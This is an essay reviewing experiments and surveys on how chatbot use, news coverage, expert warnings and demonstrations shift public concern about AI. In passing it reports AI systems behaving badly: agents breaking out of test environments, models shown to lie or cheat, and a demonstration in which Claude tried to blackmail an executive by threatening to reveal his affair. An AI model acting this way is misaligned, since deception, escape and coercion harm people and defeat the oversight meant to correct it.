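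What people hear about a chatbot before using it could also matter. MIT News described an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 310 people to be told that a chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group then talked to a system based on GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA. In other experiments, participants' expectations come from the news, so a result from 2023, when most people had heard little about AI agents breaking out of test environments, may not hold for people who read about such agents before using a chatbot.

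### Days and weeks of conversation

The experiments of 2023 lasted less than an hour and measured opinions straight away. Some later experiments were longer and used newer models. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 participants recruited at a university in Singapore chatted to GPT-4o as a friend for five minutes a night over five nights. They also spent five nights writing a journal. The order was randomized, with two days off in between.

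After the week with ChatGPT, participants saw the technology as more empathetic and more lifelike than they did after the week of journaling. Their general attitudes to AI and their tendency to see it as humanlike did not differ between the two weeks. The researchers suggest that people may think of a chatbot as a living thing of its own kind, rather than as something like a human. That would be quite a large change in how people distinguish minds from machines, though answers to a rating scale don't prove that anyone seriously believed ChatGPT was alive.

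The lack of change in general attitudes is weak evidence, both because the sample was small and because the design could hide a lasting change. The design assumes that the effects of a week of chatting wear off over two days. Of the 52 participants, 27 chatted first and journaled second. If the conversations permanently changed their views of AI, they would have carried the new views into the journaling week, and comparing their two weeks would show no difference. A lasting 10-point change would therefore show up as less than 5 points on average across all participants. Measuring attitudes before the experiment would have exposed this problem, but the researchers did not do so. The participants were also students in 2025, so few of them can have been new to chatbots.

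*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials in the United Kingdom, which tested what happens when an AI acts like a friend. In one, 2,028 adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and returned a month later for a final survey. The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to produce five versions of the model, from very warm to very cold, and randomly assigned each person to one.

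At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. The study measured this habituation directly, within the same people. After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm version were 11 points more inclined to say that AI seemed conscious, and 5 points more inclined to say that AI really is conscious and has feelings. Unlike the gap in engagement, the effect on this last belief was larger at the end than after a single conversation, when it was less than 1 point and could easily have been chance.

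These trials give the best experimental support so far for what Pollak and colleagues called epistemic drift, in which beliefs about machines change slowly through repeated conversation. Participants' enjoyment of the novelty faded while their beliefs changed. Ontological shock would predict the largest change at the first encounter. However, the final survey in the shorter trial came a month after the conversation, so a sudden but temporary change of mind could have gone unrecorded. Most participants in both trials still thought that AI wasn't truly conscious.

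Both trials compared a warm AI manner with a cold one, and everyone in them used an AI, so they can't show the effect of using AI compared with not using it. Their main results concern attachment, well-being and consciousness, not whether AI is dangerous. Someone who comes to believe that AI has feelings might fear it more, or might worry about how people treat it, as Blake Lemoine did.

The same gap appears in other recent work. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes experiments that randomly assigned people to discuss their feelings with either an AI or a human listener over about a dozen exchanges. Talking to an AI shifted people's preferences about such support even when they had not chosen it. The paper also covers a month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. That trial compared text with two kinds of voice, and personal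 conversation with other kinds, so again every participant used a chatbot.

### An algorithm as the boss

People can also encounter AI without talking to it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 American workers on a website for small paid jobs. They surveyed the workers in February 2023, when only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT. The workers then applied for a task that paid $3, and the alternative was a task that paid $1. Some were told that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a member of staff had. The assignment was actually random, and the work was the same whichever they were told.

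Four to seven days after the task, the workers received another survey, apparently from a different employer, about whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and who should get food stamps. Having had an algorithm as a boss made no difference to their answers, whether it had given them the better job or turned them down. They had noticed the algorithm, though, because it made them less satisfied with their assignment and they put in less effort.

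This null result is more informative than the one from April 2023 because the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about 0.025 on the researchers' scale. Reading some experts' favourable comments about AI moved people by about 0.044 on the same scale. People evidently didn't treat an algorithm's decision about their own pay as evidence about algorithms in government. The experiment tests whether personal experience spills over into wider attitudes, but it doesn't test shock. Participants read a sentence saying that an algorithm had picked their task, which was unlikely to astonish them because people already know machines can do that.

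### Measuring the shock itself

None of these experiments recorded how surprised participants were, although it would have been easy to ask how far the chatbot differed from what they expected. Randomly assigning people to do the same task with an old chatbot, a current AI agent or no AI would be better than just comparing surprised and unsurprised participants, because people who are easily surprised may differ in other ways. If the agent caused both more surprise and more worry than the old chatbot, merely having used AI could not explain the difference.

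It is probably too late to run an experiment on first encounters with chatbots, since most people who might use one already have. Researchers could still run one with agents, because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not have seen a system finish a day's work unaided. They could ask accountants or programmers to hand over one of their own long tasks. None of the trials described here gave participants an agent to run, and the closest any came to an upsetting task was a law-school test.

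Such an experiment can run for longer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez and Nikolovski, 2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. Some of the chatbots quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The study was designed to measure political persuasion rather than opinions of AI, but the same design could show whether a change like the one in the British experiment lasts. People in the British experiment answered within minutes of finishing the tasks. Some of them may have been expressing gratitude for help with a tedious email, which would be unlikely to last a week.

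Averages can also hide rare reactions like Kevin Roose's, which matter most to the shock hypothesis. Suppose that 2% of users are badly shaken and become convinced that AI threatens humanity, while 12% who already believed it are reassured. The measured result would be a 10-point fall, as in the British experiment, and the 2% would be about ten people out of 504. Those ten might still write essays or call their representatives, while the reassured users took no action. The experiments are therefore good evidence that using a chatbot doesn't frighten the typical person, but they are weak evidence on whether it occasionally changes someone's life.

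Haslberger and colleagues don't expect their result to be permanent. They think workers may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and it becomes clearer who is losing out, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025). In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Haslberger outlines a follow-up in which 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany will watch videos. Some of the videos simulate a personal encounter with AI as either a helpful co-worker or a competitor. The competitor is a promising addition, because the 2023 tasks used ChatGPT only as an assistant. However, seeing an actor lose work to AI, if that is what the videos show, is quite different from seeing AI do your own job.

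## Surveys before and after ChatGPT

In most experiments, using a chatbot left people's views of AI unchanged or more favourable, yet polls show that public concern rose after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Both can be true, because most people polled in 2023 had never used ChatGPT. To find out what changed, we need surveys that measured attitudes to AI both before and after ChatGPT's release. These exist only where researchers were interested in AI before most other people were.

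### The same Danes, two years apart

In the spring of 2022, researchers in Denmark asked people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. They asked the same 5,899 people again in 2024, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. The first answers were given before ChatGPT was released, so hindsight can't have affected them.

In 2022, 40% of respondents saw mainly benefits, 37% were unsure, 18% thought benefits and risks were equal, and 3% saw mainly risks. By 2024, the share who saw mainly benefits had fallen to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks had doubled to nearly 7%. The trend towards scepticism was weaker among the 1,195 respondents who had tried ChatGPT in the meantime.

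The difference was clearest among people who had been unsure. Of those who later tried ChatGPT, 29% came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who did not. People who had tried ChatGPT had about three times the odds of coming to see mainly benefits rather than staying unsure, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes and weighted the sample to resemble the wider population. Among people who already had a definite view, those who had tried ChatGPT were no more likely to become favourable or hostile, but they were less likely to become unsure.

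In the unweighted analysis, the unsure people who tried ChatGPT also had more than twice the odds of moving to "risks". Using it may therefore have helped people make up their minds in either direction, though far more decided in AI's favour. People who were already warming to AI may also have been more likely to try it.

The participants were also unusual. The panel began as a diabetes study, and about half of them had the disease. Their average age was about 65, and only 155 used ChatGPT often. The question was about AI in healthcare, and someone might welcome AI there but dread it elsewhere.

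The study's best evidence is about who chose to try ChatGPT. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, 62% of the people who would later try it already saw mainly benefits, compared with 35% of those who would not. A survey conducted only in 2024 would have found a large gap between the two groups, which a careless reader would have attributed to ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how misleading such a gap can be. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 30% of the 40 who use AI are worried about it (12 people), and 60% of the 60 who don't (36 people). If the non-users' views have never changed, the survey fits at least three different histories of the users:

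- 30% of them were worried before they tried AI, and using it had no effect.
- 45% were worried before, and their worry fell by 15 points.
- 20% were worried before, and their worry rose by 10 points.

In the last case, users became more worried after trying AI but are still much less worried than non-users. Only an earlier survey of the same people could show which case occurred.

### Less acceptance of machine decisions in Switzerland

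For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They collected the answers anonymously and compared the two waves as separate samples, so the results can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

Both surveys asked about seven decisions that AI might make: spotting fake news, pricing insurance, granting loans, diagnosing illness, choosing job candidates to interview, ending a course of medical treatment and releasing prisoners. Averaged over all seven, the answers changed as follows:

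| | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| An AI decision is definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| AI can decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The last change could be due to chance. Most people still wanted humans and AI to share the work in some way, although the proportion fell from 72% to 67%. Average acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases according to one passage of the paper, and in five according to another.

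None of these decisions requires a chatbot or an image generator. If the arrival of ChatGPT made people warier of a computer that grants loans, it also affected their attitudes to quite different kinds of AI. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the public's idea of what "AI" means may have changed between the surveys. Someone who pictured a spreadsheet formula in 2022 might have pictured a talking machine in 2023, and judged the same loan decision differently. That would be a mild version of the change in people's picture of machines that the shock hypothesis describes.

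The surveys provide very little evidence about fear of extinction, however, because the researchers gave respondents an instruction before the questions. They were to think of AI in use today and its obvious further developments, and to disregard "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Respondents may have ignored the instruction, but anyone worried about such systems had just learned that the researchers thought them unrealistic.

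Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell significantly only for loans. The views of people with university degrees hardly changed, but those with less education became more critical. In the Danish panel, people with more education were more likely to have tried ChatGPT, so first-hand use may partly explain this difference, though the two groups probably also differed in their jobs and reading habits.

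By the second survey, 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT and only 4% had never heard of it. The proportion of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI had also tripled. Baumann and colleagues think that reports of biased or invented answers probably made people more sceptical, but they did not analyse the articles' content.

### Did the press cause a panic?

A Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), did analyse the articles to find out whether ChatGPT had set off a "moral panic". Sociologists use this term for a burst of intense, hostile public discussion that exaggerates a threat. Many scholars blame the news media for such panics, but few have compared what the press published with what its readers thought.

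The researchers questioned members of a Dutch survey panel about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. They also gathered 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from the country's main newspapers and news sites. A computer program labelled each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers scored each article's tone as its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. A person checked 100 of the labels, and agreement was good.

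To estimate each person's exposure to news, the researchers multiplied three numbers for each outlet: the days per week the person read it, the number of articles it had published in the previous four weeks, and the articles' average tone. They then added up the results for all outlets. For example, a person might read one site five days a week and another two days a week. If the first published 10 articles with an average tone of −0.2 and the second published 20 with an average tone of +0.1, the person's score would be 5 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 20 × 0.1 = −6, meaning that their news was negative overall.

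News coverage made people aware of ChatGPT. The share who had heard of it rose from 56% in the first of these surveys to 88% in the last. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, the model predicts that 54% of those with fairly high exposure to the news would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But reading more negative coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The share of negative sentences in the coverage also fell slightly over the period. The researchers concluded there had been no moral panic.

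Their statistical model even shows opinion becoming slightly more favourable over time. This needs some care, because the model predicts each answer partly from the same person's previous one, so the first answers serve only as a starting point. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the averages were:

| Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

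The model therefore measures the recovery from March and April but not the fall before it, which came in the same months as Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney, the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause. The average dipped by a quarter of a point and had almost recovered by August, which is roughly what a brief, mild shock would look like. However, only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered this question, and many had first heard of it that spring. If these people were more sceptical, the average could have dropped without anyone changing their mind.

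The study has other weaknesses. It included no questions about ChatGPT before its release, and it measured people's reading habits only once, before any of these surveys. The number of usable respondents fell from 1,212 to 750. Because the press didn't panic, the study couldn't test whether panic in the press would have made readers panic too.

### Eight months in the United States

The most useful long series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the exact dates:

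| | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, when most people had yet to try it, so it is close to a measurement from before. The share who were more concerned than excited then rose by 14 points in under eight months. In the three years since, it has moved by no more than two points. (The 2021 question described AI in more detail than the later ones, so the first row is less comparable.)

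This looks like a sudden shock with a lasting effect, but people's own use of ChatGPT can hardly have caused it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew figures showing that only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023. For users alone to account for a 14-point rise, nearly four in five of them would have had to become mainly concerned, and none could have moved the other way. The British experiment that summer found no shift close to that size among people with ChatGPT accounts. Most of the newly concerned Americans must have only heard about ChatGPT or seen other people's screenshots.

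The later surveys support the same conclusion. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, but overall concern stayed almost level. If a first encounter usually made people much more worried, or much less, tens of millions of first encounters should have changed the overall level of concern.

### A level total can hide large changes

The overall share of adults mainly concerned about AI has looked stable in Pew's surveys because opposite changes in two age groups largely cancelled out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

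In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, by contrast, concern rose in every age group, by 13 points among people under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. Pollak and colleagues suggested that changing one's mind about machines would upset older people more. The pattern is consistent with this, but the 3-point difference between young and old is small, and the question doesn't measure how upset anyone was.

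Other surveys also show young adults becoming more negative about AI recently. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI will improve patients' health. Among Americans of all ages, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

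Young adults are also the heaviest users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of Americans under 50 had used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. But 48% of the under-30s expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the over-50s. This counts against any theory that familiarity steadily makes people less worried, but doesn't refute it, because the most worried young adults could be the ones who don't use AI.

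The measured trend also depends on the question. Overall concern in the Pew series barely changed between 2025 and 2026. But Semafor reported that in the Gallup-Bentley University poll, the share of all adults who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, after two years of improving attitudes. Pew asks about feelings and offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026. *No matter how you ask* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys and found that the wording changed the figures considerably. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the direction of American opinion is more reliable than any single percentage.

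### Other countries, and beliefs about machine minds

People in other countries also became more uneasy. The polling company Ipsos asked people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI made them nervous. On average, 39% said yes at the end of 2021, 52% in mid-2023 and 50% in 2024. But the share who thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52% to 55%. In a British government survey, people grew more pessimistic about AI's effect on society between 2021 and 2023, partly because of worries about data and privacy.

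Americans are still unusually worried about AI. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). People in those countries could use much the same chatbots, so the chatbots alone can't explain the difference.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes nearest to measuring ontological shock in a whole population, because its questions cover whether AI has a mind as well as whether it is dangerous. Its first results showed that Americans attributed more mental abilities to AI in 2023 than in 2021 and were more opposed to building systems with minds. By 2023, one in five thought some AI was already sentient, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

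The public changed its view of machines and wanted tighter limits on them, as the shock hypothesis predicts. But the two changes may have happened in different people, since someone who decides that a chatbot is conscious may want to protect it, as Blake Lemoine did.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 data to study which attitudes are associated with support for regulation. People who saw greater risks or trusted the government were more likely to want to slow AI development or ban some systems outright. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to. This supports the last step of the hypothesis, from fear to support for regulation, but only as a correlation. It also means that a frightened person who distrusts the government may not want it to regulate AI. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues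 found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

### Users and non-users

Worry about AI can rise in the population as a whole even while it falls among people who use AI. In another invented example, 40% of a population uses AI, and over a year worry falls by 5 points among users and rises by 15 among everyone else. Overall worry rises by 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 15 = 7 points. A newspaper could truthfully report that worry had risen as AI spread, but readers would be wrong to conclude that AI was frightening its users.

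The membership of the two groups also changes as more people try AI. In the invented survey, 12 of 40 users and 36 of 60 non-users were worried. If 20 of the unworried non-users start using AI, the worried share falls from 30% to 20% among users (12 of 60) and rises from 60% to 90% among non-users (36 of 40), even if nobody changes their mind. Real changes of membership would be less tidy, but ChatGPT use in the United States more than doubled in three years, so any comparison of users with non-users over that time has this problem unless it follows the same people.

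Users are more positive about their own chatbots than the public is about AI. In the February 2026 survey, 49% of Americans used chatbots. Thirty per cent of all adults, or about three fifths of users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society, and 16% expected it to be good. The gap was much narrower for AI's effect on them personally, which 31% expected to be bad and 23% expected to be good. Many people must be content with the chatbot they use but pessimistic about AI in general.

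Being amazed by AI may also make people keener to use it. Using international data and six further studies, the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. The link between knowing less about AI and being willing to use it was weaker for tasks that didn't seem to require such qualities.

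The less knowledgeable people apparently wanted to use AI because it awed them, whatever they thought about the danger. The researchers tested whether these people thought AI more capable, more ethical or less of a threat to humanity, and rejected those explanations. The results suggest that astonishment would make many people more inclined to use AI, whereas the shock hypothesis assumes that it would make them avoid it.

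This result may be compatible with the Swiss surveys, in which people with less education were more hostile to AI. General education differs from knowledge of AI, and people might love having AI write them a poem but still object to it deciding who leaves prison. The studies by Tully and colleagues show that awe can make people more receptive to AI, but they do not show whether it changes views of risk.

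### Jobs, politics, news and expert warnings

Fear for jobs is the best-supported rival explanation for the recent rise in concern, at least among the young. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew Research Center gives both questions by age:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
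|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

The four age groups rank in the same order by rise in general concern and by rise in expected job losses. Both rises were largest among adults under 30 and smallest among those aged 50 to 64. Four groups are too few to prove anything, and general pessimism about AI could also make people more pessimistic about jobs. Still, young people had actual job cuts to react to. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs in one day in April 2026, and that both gave investment in AI as the reason.

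Jobs can't explain everything, because people also have new objections to AI. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026, which found a sharp rise in the share who expected AI to harm the environment and schools. Young adults drove the increase. More people also thought AI was moving too fast, a view 63% already held in February. Someone can object to a data centre's electricity use, or to pupils who let a chatbot write their essays, without ever having been astonished by AI.

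Demands for government action are just as mixed. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that, in a September 2026 poll, about as many Americans wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A politician could meet the demand to protect workers with unemployment pay without doing anything to keep AI under human control.

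Party loyalty seems to matter too. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, but by June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The national share was steady, so Republicans had probably become less concerned and Democrats more. By February 2026, Democrats had also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 is a more likely reason for these changes than any difference in the chatbots that Republicans and Democrats used.

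None of this explains the 2023 jump in concern very well. The big job cuts came later, and concern rose by similar amounts at every age, including among people of retirement age. News and expert warnings fit the timing better. Between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, the public heard about Sydney, GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Pew did not repeat its question between those surveys, so its data can't show which of these events mattered, or whether concern had risen before the warnings began.

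The Dutch study is some evidence against blaming the press, since readers of more negative coverage didn't become more negative about ChatGPT. But it measured only the tone of sentences about ChatGPT. A calmly worded report that a Turing Award winner fears human extinction could be scored as neutral and still alarm readers.

If expert warnings did raise concern, the public was responding to a minority view among experts. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were much more famous than most of the optimists, and a warning from people who helped to build a technology makes better news than reassurance from their colleagues.

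## Demonstrations and arguments meant to raise concern

People can be impressed by a chatbot's abilities without thinking them dangerous, and most people in the experiments on chatbot use seem to have decided they were not. Expert warnings and staged demonstrations point to the danger directly, so they should raise concern more reliably than a first encounter.

Joe Biden saw and heard some of what AI could fake before he signed an executive order on it on 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, quote his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard voice-cloning software, which needs only three seconds of a person's voice to fake a whole conversation. Reed called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The order required leading developers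 to share safety test results with the government and told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

Reed said these experiences came in the months before the order but gave no dates, so we can't tell whether they came before Biden decided he wanted one. A Fortune headline partly credited the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, which has a rogue AI as its villain and which Biden had watched at Camp David. But *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023) also reports that the order was months in the making and that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film.

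Biden had other reasons to act. He thought the government had been too slow to deal with social media, the European Union was close to passing its own AI law, and unions and civil rights groups were pressing him. He had also questioned technology executives at several meetings. Any of this might have led him to issue much the same order even if he had never heard a cloned voice. Reed also worked for Biden, so he had an interest in portraying him as attentive.

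Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Any influence the fakes may have had on Biden did not extend to his successor.

### Why a demonstration may leave people unmoved

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2024 that concrete demonstrations often fail to persuade people who know how AI works. If researchers show that a model will lie or cheat in some situation, a knowledgeable optimist can examine the code and the training data and reply that of course it did, because a program can only follow its instructions. Nobody was hurt and nothing surprising happened, so the optimist sees no reason to change their mind. Ezra Klein's explanation of Sydney, that the chatbot was supplying the sinister story Kevin Roose seemed to want, could leave a reader similarly unpersuaded.

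Sometimes the optimist really did expect the behaviour, and then seeing it should not change their beliefs. But almost any behaviour looks predictable afterwards, even to someone who would not have predicted it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Before the demonstration, they would have given a model an 80% chance of behaving this way if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is not. Seeing the behaviour should then raise their estimate to about 17%. If they decide in hindsight that it was 80% likely either way, their estimate stays at 5%.

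Byrnes added that people are optimistic about AI for different reasons. Some misjudge how algorithms behave, but others trust companies and governments too much, or have never put the whole argument together. A demonstration of an algorithm can correct only the misjudgment about how algorithms behave. He recommended presenting it alongside quotations from people whose claims it disproves, so that viewers who had expected the result could see that others had not.

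One reader defended demonstrations by imagining a time traveller who explains the chemistry and design of a gun to someone in the past. The listener understands the explanation but still laughs at the idea that such a small object could hurt anyone from a distance, until the traveller shoots an apple out of his hand. Tyler Perry reacted in a similar way to Sora, after a year of hearing that such programs were coming. Byrnes agreed that demonstrations would persuade some people. But he thought that someone who believes no manager or government would ever allow a deadly AI to run could only be proved wrong by real deaths. (The breach of Hugging Face in 2026 did cast some doubt on that belief, because OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, but nobody staged it.)

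A sceptic in the same discussion said he would not be worried however many times researchers gave an AI a goal and it pursued that goal. But he would change his mind if a system trained only to predict text turned into an agent with goals of its own. Getting sceptics to commit beforehand to what would change their minds is probably the best defence against hindsight. Pollak and colleagues recommend this under the name "philosophical corrigibility".

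### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

Most tests have used written warnings, which are cheaper than demonstrations and easier to repeat. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

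In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Only 7 of the 40 participants raised their estimates, while 21 lowered them, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then showed 500 people the arguments without the counterarguments. 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants found just two of the ten real arguments more compelling than it. The dummy ranked lower for raising estimates, but still above two real arguments.

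The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, was the least effective. Participants were told that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, with 5% given as an example. Their average estimate beforehand was 24% and the median was 11%, so many of them were learning that experts were less worried than they were. A reader of the results suggested that this had lowered their answers, which would be a reasonable reaction.

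People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. So a changed answer is not always a change of mind, which matters when weighing surveys against reports that a talk changed someone's view. Those reports, whether from the person or an aide, depend on someone's memory of the earlier view. A before-and-after survey records the earlier view, but it also counts slips of the slider and second thoughts that people have only because they were asked twice.

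Randomly assigning some people to a comparison group can separate the effect of the warning from these influences. If people who read a warning raise their estimates by 7 points, and people who read something unrelated raise theirs by 4, the warning added about 3 points.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might understand human values better than other AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

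*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey answers from 89 people who responded both before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%.

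That sounds like a 20-point jump, but it happened because the middle answer crossed from one range into the next. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The effect was much larger among newcomers to the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
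|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row represents two people who became less worried. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds might have been inclined to say they had known little before.

The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with a title about everyone dying, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed. The results cover only half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and they exclude anyone who found the talk unconvincing and left early. There was no comparison group. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, so participants might have felt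 some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous.

Even so, the newcomers' answers are unlikely to be just noise, because random errors would have lowered some of them as well as raising others. The talk probably did persuade some people, at least for that evening. But we can't infer from this how it would affect people who had not chosen to hear it.

### Warnings read by the wider public

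Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make people aware of such risks, tested news stories on people who had not gone looking for them. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans and showed each of seven groups of 50 one article or video. Average concern about AI as a threat to humanity, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose in every group, by between 0.7 points for a Fox News video and 1.5 for items from CNN and The Economist. Average estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points. The largest of these rises followed an article in Time by Yudkowsky that called for AI development to be shut down.

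These rises are much larger than those in the AI Impacts polls. The stories were longer than the arguments and came from outlets people had heard of, which may have made them more persuasive. But this study had no comparison group either. It asked people to name likely causes of extinction, showed them a story about AI and extinction, and asked again, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

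In a later experiment, 97 Americans read a packet of warnings about AI. It described a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, and Claude tried to blackmail an executive by threatening to reveal his affair. The packet also contained an article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and part of a paper on catastrophic risks. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, even though this was the danger the packet described most vividly.

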